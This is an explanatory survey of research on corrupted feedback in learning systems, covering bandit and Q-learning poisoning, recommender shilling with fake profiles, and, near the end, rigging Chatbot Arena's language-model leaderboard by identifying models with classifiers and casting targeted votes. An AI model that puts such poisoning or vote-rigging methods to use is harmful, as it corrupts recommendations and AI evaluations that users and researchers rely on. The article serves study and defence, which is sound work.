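Imagine a learner that combines ten weather forecasters. Each day it divides its weight among them, then sees each one's loss, a score from 0 to 1 for how badly it did. This is full feedback, because the learner sees the losses even of forecasters it gave almost no weight. *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice* (Amir, Attias and colleagues, 2020) studies what happens when an attacker falsifies those losses. The corruption budget *C* is the largest change to any forecaster's loss each day, added up over all days, so fifty days of complete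 falsification give *C* = 50. The paper measures regret with the true losses, since the attacker changes only what the learner sees.

Amir and colleagues analyzed a learner that uses multiplicative weights, which give each forecaster a weight proportional to exp(−*η* × its total reported loss), where *η* is the step size. They proved that with *η* = *Δ*/2, expected regret is at most 4 log(*N*)/*Δ* + 4*C* however long the learner runs, where *N* is the number of forecasters and *Δ* is the gap in average loss between the best and the second best. With ten forecasters, a gap of 0.1 and a budget *C* of 50, the bound is about 292. Over a million days, that averages at most 0.0003 a day.

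The proof starts from the fact that false reports can distort the comparison between the learner and the best forecaster by at most 2*C* in total. Combining this with a standard bound for multiplicative weights gives *R* ≤ log(*N*)/*η* + 2*C* + (*η*/*Δ*)*R*, where *R* is the expected regret. Setting *η* to *Δ*/2 makes the last term *R*/2, and solving for *R* gives the result. Amir and colleagues also showed that a version with a decreasing step size has a bound of the same form and doesn't need *Δ* or *C* to be known in advance.

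No learner can avoid a loss proportional to *C*. Suppose one of two forecasters is always right and the other always wrong, and the attacker reports a loss of zero for both during the first *C* days. During that time the learner can only guess which forecaster is right, so on average it loses at least *C*/2.

A bound that doesn't grow with time is a strong form of washing out. *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes mistakes in this case as "not merely rare but exhausted". Mistakes can stop even though the underlying estimate is never quite right. Suppose the film with the 50 false ratings competes with a worse film whose true mean is 3.5. The better film moves back ahead after 250 honest ratings. Its average is still half a star too low, but a site that only has to pick the better film now picks correctly.

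The timing of the corruption also matters. Amir and colleagues compared two versions of the algorithm whose step size falls over time. One applies the current step size to all past losses, so every day counts equally. The other multiplies each day's losses by that day's step size, which permanently gives early records more weight. Suppose an attacker makes the better of two forecasters look as bad as possible for the first 50 days, and the true gap in their average daily loss is 0.1. The better forecaster regains the lead after about 500 honest days in the first version and about 5,000 in the second. In simulations, the second version did slightly better than the first without corruption but much worse with it.

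The damage can look smaller if researchers calculate regret from the corrupted losses. Ito (2021) did this in *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems* and proved a bound that grows only with the square root of *C*. This measure makes sense if an attacker actually makes the forecasts worse. When only the learner's records are false, as in most data poisoning, regret should be calculated from the true losses, and the damage is again proportional to *C*.

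### When one record can do unlimited damage

Amir and colleagues' guarantee requires losses between 0 and 1, which limits the effect of any one false record. Van Erven and colleagues removed that restriction for the false records. Their learner is given an upper limit *k* on the number of false records and keeps a list of the *k* + 1 largest gradients so far. At least one of these must come from an honest record, so the smallest can't exceed the largest honest gradient. The learner skips any record whose gradient is more than twice that smallest one. This filter adds a loss proportional to *k*, and they proved that no method can do better in general. False records with gradients of ordinary size still get through, but the filter limits how much each one can change the model.

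Corrupted gradients can harm a learner whose parameter can grow without limit, even when the gradients are bounded. In *Unconstrained Robust Online Convex Optimization*, Zhang and Cutkosky (2025) ran a standard learner that can increase its parameter exponentially fast to reach distant targets. The correct value was 1, and they reversed the gradient in 20 of 400 rounds. The parameter moved far from 1, and the learner incurred high regret.

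To limit the damage, Zhang and Cutkosky cap the size of each gradient and penalise large parameters. When the learner knows how large honest gradients can be, regret then grows roughly as √*T* + *k*, where *T* is the number of rounds and *k* measures the corruption. Regret of order √*T* is normal for this problem even with clean data. Over 10,000 rounds, √*T* is 100, so about 100 false gradients would change the order of the regret very little.

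### False reports about a system's own errors

Some learners use feedback to control their error rate. Online conformal prediction, for instance, gives a set of possible answers and adjusts the size of the set so that it misses the true answer at a chosen rate, such as 10 per cent. The learner enlarges future sets after a reported miss and shrinks them slightly after a reported hit. A report arrives every round, whatever the size of the set.

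*Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2026) analyses what happens when some of these reports are flipped. Its bound on the long-run error includes the number of flips divided by the number of rounds, so the effect of a fixed number of flips fades as rounds accumulate, but the effect may persist if a fixed fraction of reports is flipped. False misses and false hits partly offset each other.

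Random flips only partly offset each other here, because hits are much more common than misses. If 5 per cent of reports are flipped at random, the reported miss rate settles at the 10 per cent target while the true rate is only about 5.6 per cent, so the sets are larger than they need to be. If more than 10 per cent are flipped, the reported miss rate stays above the target even when the true rate is zero, so the learner keeps enlarging its sets until they contain every possible answer.

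At that point the learner can detect some of the false reports. A set that contains every possible answer can't miss, so any reported miss must be false. Wang and colleagues built a filter based on this, and in their main image test it brought the miss rate back to the target.

### Restarting when records contradict each other

A learner can also look for contradictions between records. *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Oki and Sakaue, 2026) considers a learner that watches someone choose from changing menus and tries to recommend what that person would pick. The person has a hidden value for each of *d* items. If they choose item A when they could have swapped it for item B, the learner records that A ranks above B.

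Honest choices always fit into a single ranking. A recommendation can be wrong only when the learner hasn't yet learned the order of some relevant pair, and the person's choice then reveals that order. Ten items form 45 pairs, so the learner can make at most 45 mistakes. Oki and Sakaue reduced the limit to the order of *d* log *d* by choosing each guess so that a mistake rules out at least 37 per cent of the remaining possibilities by volume. Their proof covers menus with a particular exchange structure, such as "choose any three of these items".

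A false choice can put two options in the wrong order. Suppose the true ranking is A, B, C, and a false record puts C above B. The learner still makes the right recommendation from a menu of A and B. When the person later chooses B over C, the records form a cycle, with B above C and C above B. The learner has no way to identify the false record, so it discards everything and starts again.

Each restart means at least one false record has arrived since the previous restart. So *C* false choices can cause at most *C* restarts, and total regret is at most of order (*C* + 1)*d* log *d*. The learner doesn't need to know *C* in advance. A false record that never causes a contradiction does little harm, because whenever the person's choice differs from the recommendation, it adds a new ordering, which either completes a cycle or counts towards the regret that learning normally involves.

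Restarting wastes honest records, and each false record can force the learner to incur the full regret of learning again. Cai and colleagues found a method with lower regret, and their main result came from an AI agent system. The method works for any kind of menu, and its regret grows as *d* + *C*, so corruption adds to the regret from learning instead of multiplying it. With 20 items and 50 false choices, ignoring constant factors, the regret is 70, compared with roughly 3,000 for the restart method. But the operator has to supply an upper limit on *C*.

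The restart method also treats ordinary inconsistency as corruption. Someone who prefers one option on Monday and the other on Friday triggers a restart just as an attacker would. If a person makes such choices at a steady rate, *C* keeps growing, and the guarantee no longer limits the total number of mistakes.

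## When does a learner's own behaviour stop it from correcting itself?

Damage fades when honest feedback keeps arriving regardless of what the learner does. In many systems, however, the learner's choices determine which feedback arrives. A website can record whether people click on an advertisement only if it shows it to them. Researchers call this a bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. In each round, the learner chooses one of several options and sees only that option's reward.

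Suppose option A succeeds 60 per cent of the time and option B 50 per cent. The learner has recorded 6 successes in 10 trials of A and 5 in 10 trials of B, so it prefers A. An attacker then inserts 20 false failures for A, which lowers A's estimated success rate to 6 in 30, or 20 per cent.

A learner that always takes the option with the better estimate now chooses B every time. New honest records of B keep its estimate near 0.5, but A's estimate never changes because no new records of A arrive. The learner would return to A only if a run of failures pulled B's estimate below 0.2, and the chance of that is less than one in 10,000. The damage therefore persists even though the attacker has stopped and every later record is honest.

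Random exploration can undo the damage. If the learner picks an option at random in 5 per cent of rounds, it tries A in 2.5 per cent of them, or one round in 40. After *n* correctly recorded trials, A's estimate is on average (6 + 0.6*n*)/(30 + *n*), which reaches 0.5 at *n* = 90. That takes about 3,600 rounds, whereas a learner with full feedback would need only 90. Because of the 20 false records, the exploring learner chooses B about 3,510 times during those 3,600 rounds and misses about 350 successes.

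Even when nobody attacks, exploration makes this learner try B in 2.5 per cent of rounds for ever, so it loses about 2,500 successes per million rounds. Designers therefore often lower the exploration rate over time, but this can bring the lock-in back. If the rate falls as 1/*t*, where *t* is the round number, the learner needs more than 10⁷⁷ rounds to try A 90 times.

### Returning to options with few records

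Upper-confidence-bound learning (UCB) explores without choosing at random. It adds a bonus for uncertainty to each option's estimate and picks the option with the highest total. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) studies a version in which the bonus is 3*σ*√(log *t* / *N*), where *N* is the number of records for that option and *σ* measures how noisy the rewards are (0.5 when each reward is a success or failure). As the learner keeps choosing B, B's bonus shrinks, while A's slowly grows.

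In the example, UCB goes back to A after about 100 rounds. Honest successes then raise A's estimate, which passes 0.5 about 200 rounds after the attack. In the long run, UCB also misses fewer successes than constant exploration. Over a million honest rounds, it tries B about 3,100 times and misses about 310 successes.

UCB recovers much more slowly from a larger burst. If the attacker inserts 200 false failures, A's estimate falls to about 0.03 and its record count rises to 210. The false records both lower the estimate and shrink the uncertainty bonus that UCB adds to it, so A's index overtakes B's only when log *t* reaches about 21, after roughly a billion rounds.

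The table gives the approximate number of rounds until A's estimate passes 0.5, if honest outcomes arrive at their average rates.

| How the learner chooses | 20 false failures | 200 false failures |
|---|---|---|
| Any rule, with full feedback | 90 | 990 |
| Always takes the better estimate | never | never |
| Explores at random in 5% of rounds | 3,600 | 39,600 |
| UCB | 200 | 1 billion |

Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this effect in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*. With high probability, UCB will not choose a suppressed option again before round exp(*Nδ*²), where *N* counts the option's records, including the false ones, and *δ* grows with the gap between the estimates. In theory, the damage from a finite burst ends, but the wait grows exponentially with the number of records.

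The researchers also simulated the attack with ten films from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. The attacker wanted the system to recommend the least popular film, and could add fake ratings within the valid range but not alter real ones. Over a million rounds, UCB chose that film 99.68 per cent of the time. When the researchers inserted the same number of fake ratings at random times, UCB chose it 0.02 per cent of the time, so the number of false records alone is a poor measure of the harm.

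The analysis assumes that the learner receives feedback only on the option it chose. Zeng and colleagues note that honest feedback from other sources, such as ratings of films people found for themselves, would dilute the fake records. If such feedback arrives at a steady rate, the attacker may need to add fake records at a steady rate too.

### False praise fades faster than false blame

Suppose the attacker instead gives B 20 false successes, raising B's estimate to 25/30, or 0.83. The learner that always takes the better estimate now chooses B every time, so it collects the records needed to correct the mistake. B's estimate falls back to 0.6 after about 70 rounds, whereas the learner would never have recovered from 20 false failures for A.

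This means that some attacks need many more false records. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (Zeng, Poon and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who can add false records only to the log from which a UCB learner starts. The attacker wants the learner to choose one poor option in every later round. If that option's true average is clearly above the lowest possible rating, the attacker only needs enough false records to make every other option look worse. The number needed then grows only as *K* log *T*, where *K* is the number of options and *T* the number of rounds.

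If the option's true rating is the lowest possible, the attacker cannot push the other options' ratings below it and must also add false high ratings for it. Honest feedback keeps diluting those ratings, so the number of false records needed rises to the order of *T*^(2/3)(*K* log *T*)^(1/3). For two options with rewards between 0 and 1 and a million rounds, the leading term of the formula is about 59,000 false records. Both results assume that the starting log holds only a handful of honest records per option. A longer honest history would make the attack harder.

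### An attacker who watches every choice

Jun and colleagues studied a more powerful attacker, which sees each choice and its true reward and can change the reward by any amount before the learner receives it. The attacker picks a target option and leaves its rewards unchanged. Whenever the learner chooses another option, the attacker lowers the reward just enough to keep that option's average below the target's.

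The learner soon treats the target as the best option and tries the others only to explore, so the attacker has to alter rewards only in those trials. Under UCB, or random exploration that falls as 1/*t*, the number of such trials grows as log *T*, and so does the total change to the rewards. Raising the target's rewards instead would require a far larger total change, because the attacker would have to alter them in almost every round.

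In simulations with two options, a learner that explored at random less often over time chose the worse option in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack, compared with 6 without the attack. UCB chose it in all but 2 of ten million rounds under attack, but in only 156 rounds without it. Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, reduced the total change to the rewards needed to attack UCB over *T* rounds to the order of √(log *T*), and proved the first lower bound on that total. At that rate, extending an attack from a million rounds to a trillion increases the total change by only about 40 per cent.

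Few real attackers control the feedback channel in this way. Someone who posts fake restaurant reviews cannot rewrite the genuine ones as they come in. An intruder in the software that matches rewards to choices could alter genuine feedback, and Jun and colleagues had that kind of access in mind.

### Algorithms that never give up on an option

*Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) presents learners designed to withstand corruption. It gives the example of click fraud, in which a program makes searches that bring up a competitor's advertisement and never clicks on it, so that the advertisement looks unpopular. Some bandit algorithms drop an option for good once its estimate is clearly below another's. In a run of *T* rounds, false records in the first few, of the order of log *T*, can make such an algorithm drop the best option, and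 it then has no way to recover.

Lykouris and colleagues run several copies of the elimination algorithm side by side and choose at random which copy handles each round. A copy that handles one round in a hundred learns slowly, but it receives only about 1 per cent of the corruption. The slower copies can override the faster ones. The algorithm does not require the corruption budget *C* as an input. Its regret grows in proportion to *C*, and they proved that a learner with logarithmic regret on uncorrupted data cannot in general avoid this growth.

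*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) presents a simpler method with much lower regret. The algorithm, BARBAR, works in periods, each roughly four times as long as the last. The worse an option looked in one period, the less often BARBAR tries it in the next, but it never stops trying any option. An option that seemed 0.4 worse than the best gets a sixteenth as many trials as one that seemed 0.1 worse. Because BARBAR estimates rewards from the latest period alone, a fixed amount of corruption soon becomes a small share of the evidence.

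Corruption adds a term of order *KC* to BARBAR's regret, whereas the earlier bound multiplies corruption by the difficulty of the problem. With ten options (*K* = 10), nine of them 0.1 worse than the best, and a corruption budget of 50 (*C* = 50), the corruption term is about 500 for BARBAR and 45,000 for the earlier bound, leaving out constants and logarithms. But the constants matter in practice. With two options, a million rounds and 95 per cent confidence, BARBAR's first period lasts nearly 18,000 rounds under the settings in the proof, so a small website might never finish it.

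### What the attacker sees before acting

Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024) show in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* that the damage an attacker can do depends on whether it acts before or after the learner chooses. Jun and colleagues' attacker acts after seeing the learner's choice, and can capture the learner with a total change to the rewards that grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. In the model of Lykouris and Gupta, the attacker has to fix the false rewards for all the options before the learner chooses one, and the damage grows only in proportion to the attacker's budget.

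Random choice protects the learner only if the attacker must decide whether to falsify a reward before seeing which option the learner picks. To discredit A, such an attacker must falsify A's reward in every round, including those in which the learner picks B and never sees the false reward. If the learner tries A once in 40 rounds, this attacker must falsify 40 times as many rewards as one who sees the choice first.

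An attacker who sees each choice before falsifying the feedback needs a budget only of the order of the learner's regret on honest data to make it lose steadily for ever. Low regret can therefore make a learner easier to attack. A learner that rarely tries options that look bad performs well on honest data, but an attacker then has few trials to falsify. Wang and colleagues' algorithm for an unknown budget has regret of order √*T* on honest data over *T* rounds. Over a million rounds, an attacker who sees its choices needs a budget of order 1,000 to defeat it, while an attacker who has to commit in advance generally needs a budget of the order of a million to defeat a robust learner.

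A learner that knows an upper limit on *C* can do much better by widening the margin of error around each estimate by *C*/*N*. In the running example, with *C* = 20 and 30 records of A, the extra margin is 0.67, so an estimate of 0.2 doesn't justify dropping A. The extra regret is of order *KC* even against an attacker who sees the learner's choices, and no algorithm can do better in general.

A similar guarantee now exists for linear bandits, where *d* numbers describe each option and the reward is a weighted sum of them. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) gives an algorithm whose regret is of order √(*dT* log *K*) + *dC*, ignoring other logarithmic factors, against an attacker who sees both the learner's choice and its uncorrupted reward. The previous bound had a larger first term, of order √(*d*³*T*). The operator still has to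 supply *C*, which is hard to know when the attacker is unidentified.

### Corrupted rewards in Q-learning

In reinforcement learning, an action brings a reward and also changes the situation the learner faces next. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps a value *Q*(*s*, *a*) for taking action *a* in state *s* and choosing well afterwards. After receiving reward *r* and reaching state *s*′, it updates the value with

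*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − *α*)*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α*[*r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)].

The maximum is over the next actions *a*′, *α* is the step size, and *γ*, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

*Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards* (Maity and Mitra, 2024) shows that if an attacker steadily replaces a share *ε* of the rewards, Q-learning still converges, but to the values that would be correct if the corrupted average rewards were the true ones. More data only brings it closer to these wrong values. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 1 and another always gives −1, and the attacker replaces 1 per cent of their rewards with −299 and 299 respectively. The average rewards become −2 and 2, so the learner ends up preferring the worse action.

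That example needs rewards so extreme that a simple range check would reject them. If the software accepts only rewards between −1 and 1, corrupting 1 per cent of them can move an average by at most 0.02. However, *Q* adds up rewards over many steps, so with *γ* = 0.99 the error can build up to 0.02/(1 − 0.99) = 2, which may be enough to change a close decision.

Maity and Mitra's robust version collects the rewards for each state and action and limits extreme ones to a cut-off before averaging them. Its error shrinks as 1/√*T*, except for a lasting term of order √*ε*. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (Maity and Mitra, 2025) extends the method to data that arrive one step at a time and proves that no method can avoid a term of order √*ε* if honest rewards can be extreme. A reward ten standard deviations from the mean that occurs 1 per cent of the time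 shifts the average by a tenth of a standard deviation, and the learner cannot distinguish a genuine reward of this kind from a planted one.

In an earlier bound, the corruption term was larger when the learner rarely visited some states or actions. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) removes this increase for corrupted rewards by updating the values once per large batch instead of after every step. The new method also tolerates false reports of which state came next.

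All these guarantees assume that the learner keeps getting data on every action, which rules out lock-in. The 2024 method receives a fresh sample for every state and action in each round, and the later methods learn from a separate policy that never stops trying any action. Trimming helps a learner interpret the records it has, but it cannot supply records of actions that are not taken.

### Loans that a lender never makes

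A lender that refuses an application never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 2012 applications to LendingClub, a US online lender. In the sample, LendingClub issued 53,367 loans, of which 8,644 defaulted, and rejected 337,277 applications. The outcome is missing for 86 per cent of the sample. From these records alone, the default rate if every applicant had received a loan could be anything from 2 to 89 per cent.

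Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes it in bail decisions, which affect whether the outcomes that risk tools try to predict can be observed. It also cites evidence that tests on approved applicants misstate how accurate and fair a credit model is for all applicants. A lender that checks its model only against its own loans may therefore miss a problem.

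*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example in which retraining fails to correct a lender's model. One group makes up 90 per cent of applicants and another makes up 10 per cent, and everyone would repay. The model has one parameter, which controls how strongly it favours the smaller group. If the lender could see all the outcomes, retraining would set the parameter to zero and the lender would accept everyone. But if the model starts out favouring the smaller group even slightly, the lender accepts only that group and sees only its repayments. Retraining then pushes the parameter to its maximum, and the lender goes on refusing 90 per cent of applicants.

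Nobody in this example falsified a record, but a burst of false defaults could create the initial bias. A refused borrower cannot show the lender that they would have repaid the loan.

Valdrighi and colleagues' remedy uses the application data of refused borrowers. The lender specifies a range for each refused borrower's probability of repaying, then trains the model to minimise the worst-case loss over those ranges. Valdrighi and colleagues proved a limit on how far the resulting model can be from the one that complete data would give. This limit grows with the share of refused applicants and the width of the ranges. In their lending experiments, the method came close to retraining with complete data. The lender can always use a range from 0 to 1, but the limit is then weak. A narrower range requires outside knowledge or data from past loans to similar people.

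### Patrols that follow past records

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols, and the patrols then produce new records. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) modelled this in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* with an urn in which red balls stand for recorded crimes in one area and black balls for those in another. Each day they draw a ball at random, send the only patrol to the area that matches its colour and put the ball back. If the patrol discovers a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

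When both areas have the same crime rate, the starting records affect each area's long-run share of patrols. If the urn starts with 10 balls of each colour, the red area's long-run share varies from run to run but averages 50 per cent. Adding 20 false red balls at the start raises that average to 75 per cent. The false records become an ever smaller part of the urn, but their effect does not fade on average, because the extra patrols they cause add accurate records in the same proportion. Inspecting the later records would not reveal the problem, since each describes a real crime.

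If the crime rates differ even slightly, say 10 and 11 per cent, the model eventually sends every patrol to the area with more crime. Ensign and colleagues wanted patrols in proportion to crime, which would give that area about 52 per cent. But the shift towards sending every patrol there can be extremely slow. From an equal start, the urn's growth rates imply that recorded crime in that area would have to grow to about 30 billion times its starting level before the area received 90 per cent of the patrols.

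Patrols concentrate in one area faster when the areas differ more and when the model discards old records sooner. Ensign and colleagues ran a simulation based on crime records and estimated drug use in Oakland, California, in which each record had a 1 per cent chance of expiring each round. Their urn model eventually sent all patrols to the area with the most recorded crime, although that area should have received 56.7 per cent of the patrols split between it and the runner-up.

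Reports from residents help because they arrive regardless of where patrols go. If reports follow the true crime rates and count as much as discoveries, the formula for an urn without expiry gives the busier Oakland area about 60 per cent of patrols, close to the correct figure. The long-run share also no longer depends on the starting records, so the effect of a burst of false records would fade. But Ensign and colleagues warn that real crime reports are noisy and vary by area and type of crime.

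They also propose correcting the records that patrols produce. If 90 per cent of patrols go to one area, the software discards 90 per cent of the crimes discovered there and 10 per cent of those discovered in the other. This cancels the effect of looking more often in one place. In simulations with PredPol, a commercial system, the corrected predictions fluctuated around the right ratio. The correction still requires some patrols in both areas, because discarding records from one cannot make up for having none from the other.

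## How do fake ratings and votes distort recommendations and rankings?

A fake rating counts as much as any other in a film's average score, but it may change one user's recommendations a lot and another's not at all, because a recommender makes a separate prediction for each person. To influence many people's recommendations, an attacker creates fake accounts whose other ratings resemble those of many ordinary users. Researchers call this shilling, or profile injection.

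### How a recommender predicts

A user-based recommender finds people whose past ratings resemble yours and looks at what they thought of the film. It predicts

*p* = *r̄ᵤ* + Σ*w*(*r* − *r̄*) / Σ*w*,

where *r̄ᵤ* is your own average rating. The sums run over the most similar users who have rated the film. For each of these neighbours, *r* is their rating of the film, *r̄* is their average rating and *w* is their similarity to you.

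Suppose Anna's average is 3.5 stars, and two neighbours, equally similar to her, each rated a film 1 star below their own averages. Her predicted rating for the film is 2.5 stars. An attacker then adds two fake profiles that are just as similar to her, have an average of 3.6 and give the film 5 stars. The mean deviation becomes (−1 − 1 + 1.4 + 1.4)/4 = 0.2, so the prediction rises to 3.7. To demote the film instead, the attacker would have the fake profiles give it 1 star.

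To predict how Anna would rate a film, an item-based recommender takes a weighted average of her ratings for similar films. Two films count as similar if the same people tend to rate them alike. Fake profiles can change which films count as similar, but not the ratings Anna gave them. If those ratings are all between 2 and 4 stars, the prediction must stay in that range.

A factor model learns a short list of numbers for each user and each item. It predicts a rating by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. For a user with (2, 0.5) and a film with (0.5, 1), the prediction is 1.5. If fake profiles that resemble this user rate the film highly, training might move the film to (1.5, 1), raising the prediction to 3.5. With the users' numbers held fixed, fitting a film's numbers is a least-squares problem much like fitting the straight line discussed earlier, so fake ratings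 move a film furthest when it has few honest ones.

### Random, average and popular-item profiles

A fake profile needs filler ratings, which are ratings of items other than the target, because the recommender measures the similarity between two users on the items both have rated. In *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, Lam and Riedl (2004) compared two kinds of filler on about a million ratings of 3,404 films by 7,463 users of the site MovieLens. In random profiles, filler ratings varied around the overall mean of 3.6 stars. In average profiles, each filler rating varied around that film's own mean. Lam and Riedl added as many as 100 fake profiles and targeted 22 films, which each had between 0 and 2,654 honest ratings.

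Popular-item profiles, also called bandwagon profiles, use well-known items as filler, so they overlap with those of many honest users. *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) compared them with random profiles on newer recommenders, including neural networks. These recommenders learn only from whether a user interacted with an item, so a fake profile has no average ratings to copy.

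| Filler | What the attacker needs to know | Rise in user-based prediction, 100 profiles (Lam and Riedl) | Rise in item-based prediction, 100 profiles (Lam and Riedl) | Users with the target in their top ten (Nguyen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.18% |
| Random | Overall mean and spread of ratings | 0.83 stars | 0.07 stars | 0.41% |
| Average | Mean rating of every item | 1.30 stars | 0.47 stars | not tested |
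| Popular items | Which items are well known | not tested | not tested | 0.62% |

The last column shows results for an unpopular item, using a factor model on a small MovieLens dataset. Popular-item profiles beat random ones in all 20 combinations of dataset and recommender that Nguyen and colleagues tried, but neither type put the target item in the top ten for more than 0.7 per cent of users. More elaborate attacks in the same comparison did better.

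The extra knowledge needed for average profiles was useful to attackers in 2004 and easy to get, since sites such as IMDb publish average ratings. Adding 100 average profiles raised the number of target films in a typical user's top 40 about twentyfold under the user-based method. The recommender's mean error on ordinary predictions rose by no more than 0.023 stars in any of the experiments, so an operator who watched only overall accuracy could easily have missed the attack.

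The 100 attack profiles were only 1.3 per cent of all accounts, but each one rated every film, so together they supplied about a quarter of all the ratings. In the spam-filter attack with dictionary words, the attack emails likewise made up a larger share of the text than of the messages. Lam and Riedl used such long profiles because the recommender gives less weight to a similarity based on few shared ratings. They acknowledged that an operator could easily spot accounts like these.

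Demotion was less predictable. Average profiles cut the target films' appearances in top-40 lists by more than 70 per cent under both methods. But under the item-based method, films targeted for demotion with random profiles appeared more often, and Lam and Riedl were unsure why.

The earlier advice that operators should prefer item-based recommenders now looks too optimistic. *Toward trustworthy recommender systems* (2007) introduced several new attacks and found that user-based and item-based methods were both highly vulnerable to some of them, although hybrids of different methods seemed more robust. The item-based method had previously resisted attacks that used generic filler ratings, which are a weaker test than attacks designed for it.

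### Promoting an item through another item

*IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that attacks on recommenders have typically needed fake accounts equal to at least 1 per cent of the user base, or 10,000 accounts on a site with a million users. The paper's attack needed fewer because it also promoted a second item, which users were already more likely to enjoy than the target item. The fake profiles contained both items, so the recommender learned to associate them and began to recommend the target as well.

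On a dataset of about 22,000 Amazon book buyers, ten such fake profiles put the target item in the top 20 recommendations for 1.1 per cent of the targeted users when the recommender was a factor model. Five profiles did so for 0.4 per cent. Ten profiles from an older attack that promoted the target directly did so for none.

The effect was much less clear on a larger MovieLens dataset. About 5 to 6 per cent of users saw the target without an attack. At the lower dose of one fake profile, that share was 0.4 percentage points higher, but two runs without an attack differed by 0.5 points. The number of honest records probably matters, since the book data had about 8 interactions per item and MovieLens had about 233. So an attacker with only a few accounts will probably do best on a site where most items have very few ratings.

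### What makes the effect last

Films with few ratings were the easiest to push into top-40 lists in Lam and Riedl's experiment with a user-based recommender. The number of honest ratings accounted for 87 per cent of the variation between films in how easily they could be pushed. New releases have few ratings, so they are the easiest items to promote, and they are often the most profitable.

Honest ratings dilute fake ones less steadily in a user-based recommender than in a simple average, because the recommender counts only the nearest neighbours, 20 in this experiment. A fake profile among Anna's neighbours keeps its full influence until enough honest users who resemble her more closely rate the film. When Lam and Riedl counted 500 neighbours instead of 20, the attack worked slightly better.

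Deleting old ratings would eventually remove the fake profiles, but, as with the constant-weight average, it would also make the next attack cheaper.

As in the bandit examples, falsely high ratings attract honest ratings that can correct them, whereas falsely low ratings keep honest ratings away. But the false prediction may influence the new ratings. Lam and Riedl cite an experiment by Cosley and colleagues in which users' film ratings shifted towards the predictions they saw, even when the researchers had manipulated those predictions.

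A simple model shows how much this could slow the recovery. Suppose a site displays a film's average rating, and each new viewer's rating is wrong by a fraction *b* of that average's error. The *m*th rating then multiplies the error by 1 − (1 − *b*)/*m*, so the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*m*^(1−*b*). If a film has 100 ratings and viewers ignore the displayed average (*b* = 0), cutting the error to a tenth takes 900 more ratings. If their ratings move halfway towards the average (*b* = 0.5), it takes 9,900 more. If they repeat the average (*b* = 1), the error never shrinks.

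### The Bradley–Terry model

Some rankings come from choices between two options instead of star ratings. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard for language models, shows a user two anonymous answers to the same prompt and asks which is better. To turn these votes into a ranking, it uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor *i* a score *θᵢ* and assumes that

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θᵢ* − *θⱼ*)).

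Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. If model A beats model B in 60 of 100 votes, the best fit gives A a 60 per cent chance of winning, so *θ*_A − *θ*_B = ln(60/40) ≈ 0.41. That is a lead of about 70 points on the leaderboard's scale.

If A leads B by 60 votes to 40, an attacker can put B ahead by adding 21 votes for B. The same 21 votes would also overturn a lead of 5,010 to 4,990, although they add only 0.2 per cent to the total. Collecting more honest votes protects a ranking only if the lead grows with them. When two models are almost equally good, a few votes can still decide their order.

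Votes between two models can change the rank of a third. Suppose A and C have split their 100 votes evenly, B has beaten C by 60 to 40, and nobody has compared A with B. B then ranks above A. If an attacker adds 21 votes for C over B, B's score falls just below C's. A's score equals C's, so A now ranks above B.

### How many votes it takes to rig a leaderboard

Chatbot Arena hides the models' names until after the vote, which makes a rigged vote harder to cast than a fake film rating. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) showed that this offers limited protection. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the words that different models use. With well-chosen prompts, the classifiers recognised the target model's answers with over 95 per cent accuracy for most of the 22 models tested.

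They then simulated an attack using the site's historical voting data. The attacker voted only when the classifier identified the target model. Moving the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127 votes, but the attacker had to submit about 206,000 prompts to get enough chances to cast them. Moving the same model up one place took 322 votes and 18,000 prompts. The bottom model, in 129th place, rose four places with 381 votes and 24,000 prompts.

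A given model appears in only about 1 per cent of Chatbot Arena battles, so an attacker who votes only when the target appears wastes nearly all the prompts. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method in which the attacker votes in every battle and picks whichever answer most helps the target indirectly, as in the example with A, B and C.

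Min and colleagues simulated vote rigging on about 1.7 million historical votes for 129 models. With 20,000 new battles, voting only for the target model raised it by about 4 places on average, while rigging every battle raised it by about 10. In a test where the target never appeared in a new battle, it still rose 5 or 6 places. They write that hundreds of votes can be enough to improve a ranking, but these average results used 20,000 new battles.

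The main simulation also assumed that the attacker always knew which models were competing. In a smaller, more realistic test with 25 models, the attacker had to identify them with a trained classifier. The average gain was about 5 places with access to past votes and 3 with only the public scores.

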